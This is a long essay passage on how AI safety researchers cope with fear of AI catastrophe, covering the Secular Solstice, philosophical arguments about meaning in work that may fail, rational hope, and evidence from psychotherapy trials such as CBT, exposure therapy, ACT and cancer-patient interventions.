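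People can also use feelings to test sincerity. In 2016 Bryan Caplan, the economist who later bet against Yudkowsky, argued that a reasonable supporter of immigration limits would be anguished about the poor people those limits keep out, and that the absence of such a mood is grounds for suspicion. The discussion in *On missing moods and tradeoffs* extends this argument to other sad facts, but also includes the objection that people who give to charity have learned that they do better to set a budget once than to agonise over every purchase. By the same reasoning, an engineer who expects a 10% chance of extinction and jokes about it may be indifferent, or she may have already agonised over it. Her colleagues can learn more by asking how she made her decision than by judging her mood.

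Hiding emotion is stressful for other people. In a 2003 study, Emily Butler and colleagues asked pairs of women who had never met to watch an upsetting film and talk about it. In some pairs, they secretly told one woman not to show her feelings. Her partner's blood pressure rose more than it did for women in other pairs, and the two got on less well. A laboratory where everyone stays composed may therefore feel tense, even to people who don't know why.

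Feeling rules also cover which dangers deserve fear. In December 2025, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote, "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?", at NeurIPS, a large AI conference in San Diego. When an audience member objected that people already knew about problems such as chatbot addiction, she replied that she kept hearing about mass unemployment and human extinction instead. Landymore describes the exchange in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*. Despite that headline, he reports what people said in public, which is weak evidence of how frightened they were in private.

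### Singing about the end of the world

Some of these people grieve together one evening each winter at the Secular Solstice. Raymond Arnold, who also wrote about deliberate grieving, started the event in New York in 2011. He once hoped it would become a mainstream holiday for atheists and sceptics, but he told Religion News Service that it now belongs mostly to the rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. The guest list for the Bay Area event included researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

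At Secular Solstice, songs alternate with speeches, and many organisers dim the lights for the saddest part and bring them back afterwards. One speech, *Why Solstice Why Lovecraft*, presents Lovecraft, who invented the shoggoth, as a dark mirror image of rationalist ideals. He was an atheist and a materialist too, but he thought it merciful that people can't put together everything they know.

Singing together does seem to bring strangers closer. In a 2015 study, Eiluned Pearce and colleagues followed adults in evening classes for seven months. The singing classes bonded faster than the craft and creative writing classes, although the others had caught up by the end. Rituals may also ease grief. Michael Norton and Francesca Gino reported in 2014 that people who lost a $200 lottery felt less upset if they performed a short ritual afterward. But that loss had already happened, and nobody appears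 to have measured how people feel before and after a Solstice.

Jeffrey Heninger went to the Berkeley Solstice in December 2023 because about five people wanted his opinion of it. He worked in an AI safety office and lived in a rationalist group house, but he was also a Christian who attended church every week. In *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, Heninger (2024) objected that the speakers treated the danger from AI as common knowledge instead of arguing for it. He thought this was an unfair way to persuade people, since they tend to believe what those around them consider normal. He accepted that he had at first taken one song's answer to the darkness as the official one, when the organisers had meant the programme as a series of reflections. His criticism still matters for newcomers, who can't ask a speaker for evidence during the event and may not realise that others singing have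 doubts.

Other people want the evening to be darker. In *Follow-through on Bay Solstice*, a fellow organiser reports complaints that a programme by a woman called Anna had not been dark enough. This puzzled the writer, who had found it the darkest large Bay Area Solstice since 2019 and suspected that the darkness had taken a form the critics didn't expect. The writer wants organisers to be free to choose a programme that moves one group deeply and ask the rest to be patient, rather than having to try to please everyone each year. A speech about dying children, for example, might comfort a father who has felt alone with that fear all year, but leave someone who had only just stopped thinking about it upset for weeks.

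Organisers can at least let people choose whether to attend by warning them in advance. The invitation to the *Boston Secular Solstice 2024* (2024) told first-time guests to expect talk of death and social pressure to join in the singing. It also promised that "Tomorrow will be brighter than today". Days lengthen after the winter solstice, so the promise is literally true regardless of what happens with AI.

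## Finding meaning in work that will probably fail

A Solstice song may comfort a researcher for an evening, but the next morning she returns to a project that will probably fail. If everyone dies anyway, nobody will use her results or remember that she tried. Philosophers have asked how much of what people do would still be worth doing if humanity were about to end. People who work on AI risk have found several reasons to keep going.

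### What depends on people living after us

In his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after one dies. He later turned the lectures into the book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013).

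He thinks that most people would be dismayed, even though they wouldn't live to see the collision, and that many would lose interest in what they were doing. A cancer researcher may work cheerfully towards a cure she doesn't expect in her lifetime, but she would probably stop if she knew about the asteroid. People might also see less reason to have children, protect a forest or write a novel.

Some of this dismay would be horror at the early deaths of friends and family. To set that horror aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for 25 years. Everyone alive can expect a normal lifespan, but humanity will end with them. James imagines people becoming so listless that the government opens pornography shops to revive their interest in sex. Scheffler supposes only that people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities.

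He then points out that everyone now alive will soon be dead anyway, yet no government treats this as a crisis. The infertile world differs only in that nobody will be born to replace them. He argues that, in this one respect, people care more about strangers who do not exist yet than about their own survival. He himself would rather die sooner and have humanity continue than live longer as the last person on Earth. He admits that all this rests on guesses about how people would react.

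Scheffler expects some things to keep their importance. People would still want relief from severe pain, and they would still want friends, although friendships usually draw on outside interests that might fade. Games might survive too, because a hotel on a Monopoly board never mattered outside the game, but people may enjoy games mainly as a rest from things that do matter. People would also still care whether humanity survived, even if they were sure it wouldn't.

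An alignment researcher is better placed than the cancer researcher because her work would still matter. Both also have more reason to work than anyone in Scheffler's scenarios, where the end is certain and nobody can prevent it. If the chance of catastrophe is 40%, there is a 60% chance that patients will be around to benefit from a cure.

### Whether a last generation's work is worthless

A person can lose interest in something that is still worth doing. Scheffler imagines a historian who abandons his research on Bulgarian military history in a world where humans have become infertile. The historian may have discovered that the value of his research depended on future readers, or he may be making a mistake. Scheffler is unsure which, though he thinks cancer research would lose most of its point.

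Harry Frankfurt, who wrote one of the book's replies, thought that music, friendship and the pleasure of understanding something would keep much of their value because people care about them for their own sake. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, also argues that value and meaning might survive in both scenarios.

Susan Wolf, another respondent, took up Scheffler's example of a boy in the film *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe will eventually break apart. The audience laughs because that is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks people need humanity to survive long after them, but not forever. Wolf asked why the date should make so much difference, and suggested that if a distant end doesn't make homework pointless, a near one may not either.

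Mark Johnston, reviewing the book for Boston Review, compared the problem to a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with money from later ones and collapses when nobody new joins. If each generation's efforts got all their value from the next generation, the last generation's efforts would have no value, and so neither would those of any generation before it.

The objection is much weaker if only part of the value comes from later people. Suppose that a generation's work is worth 1 in itself, plus half of whatever the next generation's work is worth. With n generations still to come, its total value is

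2 − (1/2)^n

In this invented example, the last generation's work is worth 1, the work of the generation before it is worth 1.5, and the work of a generation with ten still to come is worth 1.999. An end in the distant future barely reduces the value of work done now, which would explain why the boy's refusal is funny. A very near end cuts that value in half. A researcher who expects to belong to the last generation would have lost a great deal, but her work would still be worth something.

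### Trying to open the vault

Yudkowsky wanted discouraged people to aim for dignity, by which he meant better odds of survival, instead of survival itself. Alex Turner, who later worked at Google DeepMind, objected in a 2022 essay that accepted, for the sake of argument, that humanity was probably doomed.

Turner imagines that your mother is starving inside a professionally secured vault and you are not a burglar. He thinks it would be odd to look for "dignified" plans and to avoid setting your heart on opening the door. You would look for a way to get her out, knowing that you would probably fail, and he thinks you would be more likely to find a good plan that way. He also quotes an older essay of Yudkowsky's against him, in which Yudkowsky wrote that somebody who only wants to "try" to make a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket and feel that she has tried.

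Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that people with a specific, difficult goal usually perform better than people who just try to do their best. But in a 1989 study by Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman, air force trainees who were still learning a complicated air traffic control task did worse when they had a performance target. Alignment researchers are also still learning what works, so "solve alignment" may be a poor target for a newcomer's first year.

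Turner's practical advice suits that stage better than his slogans do. He wanted the field to train many researchers even before it had a promising direction, so that enough people would be ready if somebody had a breakthrough. He would tell a newcomer that the situation was bleak and she had little chance of saving the world, then suggest what to study if she still wanted to help. He also wanted people to have fun, make close friends and build better institutions for things like childcare. He admitted that his way of motivating himself might not work for most people. One reader warned that people so intent on winning can forget how little of the situation they see.

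Soares, who advised people not to match their mood to the state of the world, offers a different source of motivation in the same series of essays. He had watched friends conclude that because they were too small to fix the world's problems, nothing mattered. He thinks they were confusing hopelessness with meaninglessness. He argues that nobody would despair over a universe that had always been cold and empty, so their despair showed that they had found something worth saving. When he feels the same despair, he uses it to strengthen his resolve, and he says it motivates him more reliably than guilt does.

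Despair usually reveals what a person cares about. But a father whose child has an incurable disease already has all the resolve he could need and still lacks a treatment. Similarly, a researcher can have the resolve to keep working without knowing whether her project is any good.

### Acting well whatever happens

Some people in the field try to rely less on results. In *Solemn Courage*, aysja (2026) describes writing a book meant to help reduce the threat from AI, and sometimes forgetting how a few sentences could do that. When the doubt passes, the threat is no smaller. The writer still cares about the outcome but draws the motivation to write from something else. In *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky says he usually tells journalists that he copes by disliking drama and remembering that the situation isn't about him. He doubts that his methods will help anyone else.

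Stoic philosophers gave the example of an archer who does everything he can to hit the target, though a gust of wind may still carry the arrow away. If he judges himself by how well he shot, he hasn't failed when the wind makes him miss.

Johannes Mayer went further in an essay about being at peace with doom, claiming that people can work hard to prevent catastrophe while believing that nothing they do will make any difference. He points out that players enjoy video games in which enemies keep coming until they overwhelm everyone, and that the players still try their best. He reached a similar calm by no longer wanting the doom to go away or grasping for hope, while his deliberate reasoning stayed aimed at preventing it. He credits meditation, but concedes that he hasn't managed to explain how to do it.

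A reader objected that effort with no chance of success has no purpose. Yudkowsky awards dignity only for improving the odds, so someone who is sure her project is useless should look for another. Mayer agreed that people should choose whatever is most likely to help. He had used the extreme case to show that if people can be calm and productive when there is no chance of success, they can also be when there is some chance.

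A researcher who thinks she might just succeed may find it harder to be at peace than one who is certain of failure. Dylan Smith and colleagues reported such a difference in 2009 among patients who had recently had a colostomy, an operation that leaves a person dependent on an external bag. Over six months, those with a permanent colostomy became more satisfied with their lives, while those whose surgeons might later reverse it did not.

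Mayer also describes an online strategy game he seemed sure to lose. He ran out of resources, defended his base with boxes of dirt, and eventually won. The story is a good reason to doubt one's own certainty of defeat, but it can't show that futile effort is worthwhile, because his effort succeeded.

The archer analogy has the same limitation. An archer can be proud of a shot that the wind spoiled, but he needs a target to tell a good shot from a bad one. Knowing she acted well can console a researcher after a failure, but she still has to ask what might work when she chooses her next project.

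### What the work gives people now

Other reasons for working don't depend on the future. Spencer Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that believing one has important work to do can be very motivating and can connect a person to others who share the idea. Some of his survey respondents felt better once they began such work. These benefits should hold up fairly well under Scheffler's test, because friendship and comfort do.

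Greenberg added that people in many fields are drawn to the feeling of having special knowledge about the fate of the world. Members of a doomsday cult can also find purpose and close friends, so a researcher can't infer from her sense of purpose that her work is useful. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, noticed that she had told herself she worked hard purely for impact, when she also wanted people to admire her. That isn't shameful, but admiration may keep someone on a fashionable project after she has stopped believing in it.

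Present life can also be a reason to work less. Bloom's wife could still promise their baby a house full of love. If a researcher thinks her project adds nothing, she may do more good at home. Turner disliked the idea of everyone retreating to their families for ten years. He said he would feel like a cornered animal, and that if an unexpected chance to survive appeared, nobody would be left at work to use it.

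Another reason to continue, based on his second point, is to act for the worlds where effort counts, because a researcher's choices can't save the others. Mayer imagines a future in which people survive and asks what he must have done to help bring it about.

Focusing on the scenarios where effort counts can help a researcher choose a project, but it is a poor guide to how much of her life to give to the work. Her work helps only in those scenarios, but she loses time with her family, such as her daughter's school play, in every scenario.

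### How hope can be rational at 5%

Hope requires less than optimism, which is the belief that things will probably go well. On the traditional philosophical account, a person hopes for something if she wants it and thinks it is possible but not certain. By this definition, a researcher who puts humanity's chance of survival at 5% can still hope for it.

The philosopher Adrienne Martin thinks the definition leaves something out. In *How We Hope* (2013), she describes two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, who join a trial of an experimental drug. Both want to be cured, and both put the chance below 1%, but Bess's hope of a cure keeps her going, while Alan joined mainly to help future patients. Martin argues that they differ because a hopeful person treats the chance as good enough to justify imagining the outcome, making plans around it and taking comfort in it.

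She therefore separates estimating the chance of survival, which should depend only on evidence, from deciding how much time and feeling to give that chance, which depends on what doing so does for a person's life. A researcher who puts the chance at 5% can rationally picture her daughter's graduation, and even save for it, if this helps her live or work and doesn't raise her estimate. To check whether hope has changed her estimate, she could imagine a ticket that pays $100 if humanity survives. A hopeful researcher and a despairing one who both believe the chance is 5% should value the ticket at $5. If the hopeful one would pay $20, her hope has probably affected her estimate.

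Philip Pettit defends a stronger kind of hope, in which a person sets aside a discouraging estimate and acts as if the good outcome were more likely, so that she doesn't waver with each piece of bad news. This might help a researcher finish a dull set of experiments, but it would be dangerous when she is choosing between plans or advising a company, because she would be relying on the kind of hopeful assumption Yudkowsky warns against.

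Despair also involves more than a low estimate of the chance of success. Somebody who buys a lottery ticket is almost certain to lose, but she doesn't despair, because losing costs her so little. Menges and Altehenger (2025), in *The Value of Climate Despair*, describe despair as an intense emotion in which a person typically thinks that something terrible has happened or very probably will, suffers over it, and often withdraws and loses motivation. A researcher's pain and withdrawal could therefore ease while she still puts the chance of doom at 95%.

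Menges and Altehenger also see some value in despair. They think it can be a fitting way to recognise a great loss, and that a pause in activity may let a person reconsider her values and find a better strategy. Someone who despairs over a future disaster may still believe she can do something to prevent it, even if she will probably fail. They don't claim anyone ought to despair. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can hope and despair at the same time.

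Jonathan Lear describes a more unusual hope in *Radical Hope* (2006), his study of Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people in what is now Montana. A Crow warrior won honour by planting a stick in the ground during battle and refusing to retreat past it. Once the buffalo had gone and the Crow had moved onto a reservation, nobody could do this any more, and the old idea of a brave life stopped making sense. Plenty Coups said of the time that followed, "After this nothing happened." Yet he trusted that his people could live well again in some way he couldn't yet imagine. He urged them to learn from others, partly because of a childhood dream about a chickadee that learns by listening. The Crow kept part of their land.

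Lear's account suits people who fear that AI will leave humanity alive but take away the work and skills that give their lives meaning. It fits extinction much less well, because somebody must survive to discover a new way of living. *Eco-Miserabilism and Radical Hope* applies the idea to writers who think it is already too late to prevent climate breakdown, and argues that their gloom can be useful because it destroys comforting fantasies. A researcher could similarly give up the idea that her career will still exist in twenty years and stay open to a good life without it.

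### A project with a 1% chance

The researcher with a small daughter and a p(doom) of 40% is building a test to detect deception in AI systems. She gives it a 1% chance of ever stopping a company from releasing a dangerous system. But she expects people to survive in 60% of possible futures, nearly always for reasons unrelated to her test. If her project failed in one of those futures, it would be an ordinary failure, because her students would carry on and other people could learn from her mistakes. Scheffler's problem arises only in the 40% of futures where people don't survive.

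If she cares most about raising the odds, she should compare the project with others. Another job might offer a 3% chance of stopping an equally dangerous release. Unless she has some other reason to stay, she should take that job, even though she would probably fail there too.

Turner would have her ask what stands between the test and success. Perhaps she thinks there is a 10% chance that it works and, if it does, a 10% chance that a company uses it:

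0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

She has spent two years on the first problem and hardly any on the second. If a month of talking to engineers raised the chance of adoption to 30%, the project's overall chance would rise to 3%, and she wouldn't need the other job. Soares's resolve might help her get through that month, but it wouldn't have helped her identify the difficulty.

Judging herself by how well she acts, she would run careful experiments and publish the result if the test failed. She could be proud of that in the other 99% of cases. Mayer's calm might help her hear bad news from a colleague without defending the method. Neither would give her a reason to move to the second job, since she could work just as honestly where she is.

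If she thought about the worlds where her effort makes a difference, she would notice that someone else will have to run the test after she has moved on, so she might write clear instructions and train a student to use it. She might also consider working every Saturday for a year, which she guesses would raise the chance of success from 1% to 1.1%. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the extra work would change nothing, but in every case she would lose fifty Saturdays with her daughter. If catastrophe did come, those might have been among the last Saturdays they could have spent together.

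Martin's kind of hope would let the researcher enjoy imagining, on her way to work, an engineer calling to say that the test had caught something. She should still put the project's chance of success at 1% when she applies for her next grant.

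## Psychotherapy when the feared event may happen

A researcher who seeks therapy for this dread may find that the therapist has never heard of alignment. Someone who wanted help with thoughts of AI doom reported on LessWrong that two sessions had produced only blank looks. Bella, one of Ivanov's fictionalised clients, had a therapist who treated her fear as irrational. She was already an anxious person, and feeling that even her therapist didn't understand her made her more anxious.

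Bella's therapist may have been using a method that usually works. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) changes distressing thoughts and habits, often by testing the thoughts against evidence. Suppose a woman concludes that a friend no longer likes her because the friend hasn't answered a text message. When her therapist asks for the evidence on both sides, she remembers that the friend is always slow to reply and invited her to dinner last week, and she feels better. The method suits exaggerated fears because the facts are easy to find and mostly reassuring. A man who gives his next flight a 5% chance of crashing overestimates the risk by a factor of tens of thousands, as accident records will show him.

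Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that asking for evidence is unhelpful when a client fears an existential risk, because the client has usually thought about the evidence already and concluded that the danger is real. The therapist probably knows less about the risk than the client does. If the therapist argues about alignment and loses, the client has another reason for alarm. Even a successful argument may reassure the client only until they next read the news.

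The standard method works better for some other fears about AI. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026) reviews the psychiatric literature and recommends CBT for people who overestimate threats from AI. In one example, a patient who thinks AI will completely replace her job learns to think that it may automate some tasks while her judgement and relationships still matter. That correction is sensible for many nurses and teachers, but it is hard to find an equally honest way to soften the thought that AI may kill everyone.

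### Thoughts that evidence can still settle

CBT therapists sometimes describe anxiety with a rough formula:

anxiety = (likelihood × awfulness) / (ability to cope + chance of rescue)

The formula shows that a therapist can help a researcher without changing her estimate of the probability. Suppose the researcher with a p(doom) of 40% rates the awfulness at 10, her ability to cope at 1 and the chance of rescue at 1. Her anxiety is 0.4 × 10 / (1 + 1) = 2. If therapy raises her ability to cope to 3, her anxiety falls to 1. To get the same result by arguing about AI, the therapist would have to persuade her to lower her p(doom) to 20%. Nobody measures anxiety in these units, and "coping" here has to mean living with the threat, because the event itself would kill her.

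Many of the thoughts that keep a frightened person frightened are also easier to test than her forecast:

| What the researcher thinks | How she could test it |
|---|---|
| "AI will probably kill us." | She can't in therapy. |
| "If I relax, I'll stop caring about the problem." | Take every evening off for two weeks and compare the work she finishes. |
| "I'd fall apart if I let myself think about my daughter's future." | Think about it for ten minutes with the therapist present. |
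| "I have to read every post on the day it appears." | Read them once a week and note what she missed that mattered. |
| "My colleagues would lose respect for me if they knew." | Tell one colleague she trusts. |

Some of these tests may confirm the thought, for example if her work does suffer when she takes evenings off. She and her therapist learn from that result too.

### How much fear to keep

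Greenberg suggests a thought experiment from David Burns, a psychiatrist whose books popularised CBT. The patient imagines a magic dial that controls how much of an emotion she feels, and says where she would set it. Burns had noticed that some patients resisted treatment because they thought he wanted to eliminate their fear, which seemed wrong to them.

Rodriguez, who was interviewing Greenberg, said she was drawn to the idea that constant fear was proportionate to the facts. When he asked her about the dial, she found that she would turn it far down, though not to zero. Her estimate of the danger hadn't changed, but she was now considering how much fear was useful to her.

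The researcher could begin by listing the effects of last month's fear. Perhaps it pushed her to finish a safety test she had been putting off, but it also kept her awake on nine nights and made her shout at her daughter. She might decide that she wants her fear to be at 20 instead of 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. This number gives her and her therapist a goal they both accept, which Bella and her therapist never had, though choosing it doesn't reduce the fear. She should also check now and then that her p(doom) hasn't fallen just because her fear has.

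### Checking less

Greenberg has a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified of flying. The friend studies the weather reports and cancels if they look doubtful, so from each safe landing he learns only that flying is safe when he has checked the weather. A researcher who reads the AI news every night may likewise come to feel that she got through the night because she had checked the news.

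Rodriguez pointed out that flying is safe, whereas AI may not be. But following every update doesn't make anyone safer. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of checks turn up no new danger and only remind people of one they already knew. If he is right, someone who checks 40 times a day gets about one piece of news and 39 reminders. A single summary at five o'clock would give them the news without the reminders.

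He subscribes to a service that sends one news story a day. Someone who works on AI needs more than that, so he advises her to choose a few sources she trusts to report whatever matters, so that she can stop monitoring the news the rest of the time. Jo adds that people should avoid searching before bed or when they are already anxious. If the researcher's job requires her to respond quickly to incidents, her team could take turns being on call, and the person on duty could phone her if she is needed.

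People also scroll to rest, even though it may leave them tenser. Greenberg recommends replacing scrolling with something that meets the same need, such as a walk or a call to a friend. Someone who replaces it with more work will probably be scrolling again within the week.

### When she can't stop checking

Some people can't keep to such limits. In *An appeal to people who are smarter than me*, the content writer describes a search for reassurance that resembles the rituals of obsessive-compulsive disorder. A standard treatment for the disorder is exposure with response prevention, in which the patient deliberately faces whatever sets off her fear and then doesn't perform the ritual. In a 2005 trial by Edna Foa and colleagues with 122 adults, 62% of those assigned to this treatment improved substantially, compared with 8% of those assigned to a placebo pill.

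The content writer and her therapist might rank her triggers from mild to severe, perhaps from a headline about a new chatbot to an interview with a famous pessimist. She would start by reading the headline and rating her distress from 0 to 100, without looking up what anyone else thinks. When she felt the urge to search, she would notice it and carry on with what she was doing, such as making dinner. She would repeat this on other days until she could read such headlines without searching, then move on to the next trigger on the list.

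Rumination is harder to prevent than visible rituals because it takes place in the person's head. A researcher may lie awake at two in the morning, repeatedly going over the same argument about deceptive AI. She could ask whether the last ten minutes have produced a decision or a new idea. If they haven't, she can answer the worry with "maybe, maybe not" and return her attention to her breathing or the sound of the rain. Even a reassuring counterargument would continue the ritual, because she would soon need another.

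A person who fears she has left the stove on can learn that the house doesn't burn down, but a researcher can't learn from an uneventful evening that AI is safe, because even a confident pessimist didn't expect catastrophe that evening. She can still learn that the urge fades and that she can bear not knowing. That is probably enough to make the treatment worth trying, although no trial appears to have tested it for fear of AI. Someone who reads one sad article and goes to bed doesn't need this treatment. Anyone who wants to imagine the catastrophe in detail should do so only with a trained therapist.

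Jo recommends a different kind of exposure, in which patients gradually use AI tools, beginning with easy tasks such as summarising a document. This could help an office worker who has been avoiding them, but a researcher who tests AI systems all day already gets plenty of this exposure.

### Acting before hope returns

Greenberg compares depression to being trapped in a cave with enough water and mushrooms to survive but nothing worth doing. Thoughtful people tend to assume they must answer the question of meaning before they can act. Behavioural activation is a treatment that doesn't require an answer. The patient lists things she used to enjoy or value, predicts how much she will enjoy each one, does it at a set time whatever her mood, and then rates how much she enjoyed it. A researcher might predict 2 out of 10 for an hour at the swimming pool with her daughter and afterwards give it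 6. Greenberg says depressed people usually enjoy such things more than they expected.

Behavioural activation is simple enough that therapists need relatively little training to deliver it. In 2016 David Richards and colleagues compared it with CBT in 440 adults with depression, using less highly trained staff for behavioural activation than for CBT. A year later, the average score on a 27-point depression questionnaire was 8.4 in both groups.

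In *No, impending AGI doesn't make everything else unimportant*, Ivanov quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who had worked on the atomic bomb and felt after the war that building new things was pointless. Feynman sat in a New York restaurant working out how much of the city a Hiroshima-sized bomb would destroy, and thought people who were building a bridge were crazy. He lived for another four decades, and many people used new bridges in that time. His example shows that a strong feeling of pointlessness can be wrong, though it can't show that AI is safe.

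A researcher who feels hopeless and keeps missing grant deadlines could start by writing one paragraph of the application at ten on Tuesday morning. Behavioural activation won't help her decide whether the project deserves the money, but she can do that later. Her list of planned activities should also include things other than work, since a fuller work schedule might have made Dmitry, Ivanov's burnt-out student, worse.

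### Acceptance without giving up

Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) helps people make room for painful feelings while they act on their values. Jo describes a technique in which a patient changes "I will fail because of AI" to "I am currently having the thought that I will fail because of AI". The researcher could do the same with "my daughter won't grow up". She doesn't have to believe the thought is false to reword it this way, so the technique suits a fear that may be well founded. She would then notice the tightness in her chest without trying to get rid of it, and ask what she wants to do this afternoon as a mother or a scientist, even if she is still afraid. Bloom's approach to his grief draws on therapies of this kind.

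Greenberg warns that people easily misunderstand the word "acceptance". He imagines a patient who will probably die within a year but has some chance of surviving if she does everything right. She can accept that she may die and still take every treatment. If she denied the danger, she might skip appointments, and the thoughts she was pushing away would probably keep coming back.

He also compares acceptance to adjusting one's expectations. A bank balance of $7,000 feels terrible to someone who has just lost $3,000 and wonderful to someone who has just gained it. He argues that people suffer for longer if they keep measuring their lives against a balance they no longer have. This works well for a loss that has already happened, but with a p(doom) of 40%, it is unclear what the new balance should be. If the researcher adjusts to extinction, she will be treating her living daughter as lost,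 and if she doesn't adjust at all, every bad headline will shock her again. She can still accept the uncertainty itself, because that doesn't require her to assume either outcome. She doesn't know whether her daughter will grow up, and that would be true even if her p(doom) were 4%.

### Trials with people in real danger

The best evidence about treating realistic fear comes from cancer patients, whose therapists cannot honestly tell them that nothing is wrong. In *Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully (CALM)*, Rodin, Lo and colleagues (2018) tested a short therapy on 305 people in Toronto with advanced cancer, most of whom could expect to live 12 to 18 months. CALM usually takes three to six sessions. Patients talk about managing symptoms and dealing with doctors, changes in themselves and their close relationships, what gives their lives meaning, and the future, including death.

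The investigators randomly assigned 151 patients to CALM plus usual care and 154 to usual care alone. After three months, the CALM patients scored 1.09 points lower on the same 27-point depression questionnaire, or 0.23 standard deviations. After six months, they scored 1.29 points lower, or 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen CALM patient would be less depressed at six months than a randomly chosen usual-care patient about 58% of the time. The benefit was modest, but the patients had good reason to be distressed, as 206 of the 305 had died by a year after the trial ended.

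Everyone in the trial knew who was getting the therapy, and the other patients received no comparable attention, so some of the benefit may have come from having someone to talk to. A German trial could test this because it compared CALM with ordinary supportive counselling. Its protocol, *Efficacy of a brief manualized intervention Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully (CALM)*, describes a plan to follow both groups for six months. In 2020 Anja Mehnert and colleagues reported that depression had eased about equally in the two groups. That is encouraging for a researcher whose local therapist offers only supportive counselling.

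CALM eased distress about death only in patients who began with a moderate amount of it. For them the effects were larger, at 0.46 standard deviations after three months and 0.68 after six. The most frightened third did not clearly benefit, and Rodin and colleagues suspect that such patients may feel too overwhelmed to talk about dying. Someone who panics whenever she thinks about AI may need help with the panic before she discusses what extinction means to her. *The Present State of Existential Interventions Within Palliative Care* notes that CALM also did not improve patients' spiritual well-being, which includes their sense of meaning and peace.

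William Breitbart's meaning-centred psychotherapy focuses on that sense of meaning. It draws on the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who argued that people can find meaning even in unavoidable suffering. In a 2015 trial by Breitbart and colleagues, 253 people with advanced cancer joined either meaning-centred groups or ordinary support groups. The meaning-centred groups improved more in spiritual well-being, depression, hopelessness and the wish to die sooner, but not in anxiety. In a 2018 trial with 321 patients, the one-to-one version did better than usual care but only slightly better than supportive therapy. These results suggest that meaning-centred therapy would suit a hopeless researcher better than an anxious one.

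Someone with a p(doom) is more like a survivor of a curable cancer, who doesn't know whether it will return, than a person with advanced cancer, who knows roughly what is coming. In *Randomized trial of ConquerFear*, Butow, Turner and colleagues assigned 222 Australian survivors whose fear of recurrence was above the clinical threshold to five sessions of either a therapy called ConquerFear (121 people) or relaxation training (101 people), so both groups got similar attention. According to The ASCO Post's *Novel Psychosocial Intervention for Fear of Cancer Recurrence*, the sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes and 89% of the patients had had breast cancer.

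ConquerFear trains cancer survivors to direct their attention, accept difficult feelings, follow a sensible schedule of medical checks and set goals based on their values, rather than trying to convince them that they are safe. It also addresses beliefs about worry itself, such as "worrying keeps me ready". *Conquer fear* (Butow, Bell and colleagues, 2013), the trial's protocol, lists "detached mindfulness" as a keyword. This term means noticing a worry without following or fighting it.

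Total fear fell more with ConquerFear than with relaxation, and the advantage remained six months later. On a separate measure of severity, ConquerFear had an advantage at three months but not at six. Only 42% of the people the investigators reached agreed to take part, so the result may not apply to people who would rather not talk about their fear.

Another trial combined face-to-face CBT with online sessions for people who had had breast, prostate or bowel cancer. Healio's *Blended cognitive therapy reduces fear of cancer recurrence* (2017) reports that a third of those who received the therapy improved by a clinically significant amount, compared with nobody in the control group.

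Therapies that don't dispute how likely the feared event is may also work better. *Adapting an in-person acceptance and commitment therapy–based psychological intervention* says that newer forms of CBT, such as ACT, help more with fear of recurrence than traditional CBT. In a 2019 analysis, Nina Tauber and colleagues found an average effect of 0.42 standard deviations for the newer forms and 0.24 for the traditional ones. They compared separate trials with different patients, so the gap may have other causes.

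### Where the comparison with cancer fails

A clear scan can reassure a cancer survivor with real evidence, but AI researchers have no equivalent. A survivor may also go days without hearing about cancer, while a researcher works all day on what she fears and then has dinner with friends who fear it too.

One of CALM's clearest benefits was helping patients feel better prepared for the end of their lives, for instance because they had settled their finances and made sure their families were ready. Meaning-centred therapy also asks patients what they will leave to others. Somebody who expects everyone to die together can't take much comfort from making a will, but she can still tell people she loves them, which is worth doing even if nobody survives.

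Patients can rarely help find a cure for their own disease, but a researcher may believe that resting for an hour really harms humanity, so she may need help with guilt as well as fear. But she isn't in pain or exhausted by chemotherapy, and might benefit more from therapy than the patients did. The trials can't settle this, and they followed people for only about six months, whereas fear of AI could last for decades.

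Jo writes that studies of treatment for AI anxiety are limited, and describes none with AI safety researchers. No such trial appears to have been published. The closest evidence comes from Rethink Wellbeing, a nonprofit that runs free CBT groups in which participants support one another. In 2026 its operations lead said that participants in earlier groups, who came from the wider effective altruism community, seemed to have gained four to eight productive hours a week. That would be a large gain, 10% to 20% of a 40-hour week, but she mentioned no comparison group, and many participants might have improved anyway.

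Rethink Wellbeing planned to give AI safety a high priority in its next round, in November 2026. It could learn much more by randomly assigning people to start immediately or wait three months. To detect an effect as large as CALM's at six months, it would need about 190 people in each group, which would probably take several rounds.

### Whether a therapist should have a view

Some people in AI safety want a list of therapists who already understand the field. Such a list would have helped Bella, since she wouldn't have had to defend her fear before getting help with it. But a therapist who shares her estimate could easily mislead her. If she chose him because he worries about AI, his agreement isn't new evidence about the danger, although it may feel like a professional's confirmation. He may also be as frightened as she is.

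Other therapists would stay neutral on whether the belief is true, much as they might with a client's religion. They would ask what it means to the client and how it affects her life. Greenberg gives people similar advice for talking to sceptical relatives. "My work frightens me and I can't stop thinking about it" usually gets more sympathy than a defence of the forecast. Neutrality can look like disbelief, but a therapist could avoid this by saying that experts disagree, that she can't tell who is right, and that she can help with the client's sleeplessness in any case.

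Jo thinks clinicians should judge whether a fear has become out of proportion to the actual threat. Nobody knows how great the threat of extinction from AI is, and AI researchers disagree widely about it. A therapist who calls a 40% estimate of extinction irrational is therefore taking a side. Meindertsma and Ivanov discuss psychological reasons for dismissing the risk as well as for expecting doom, and a therapist who looked only for reasons for expecting doom would also be taking a side.

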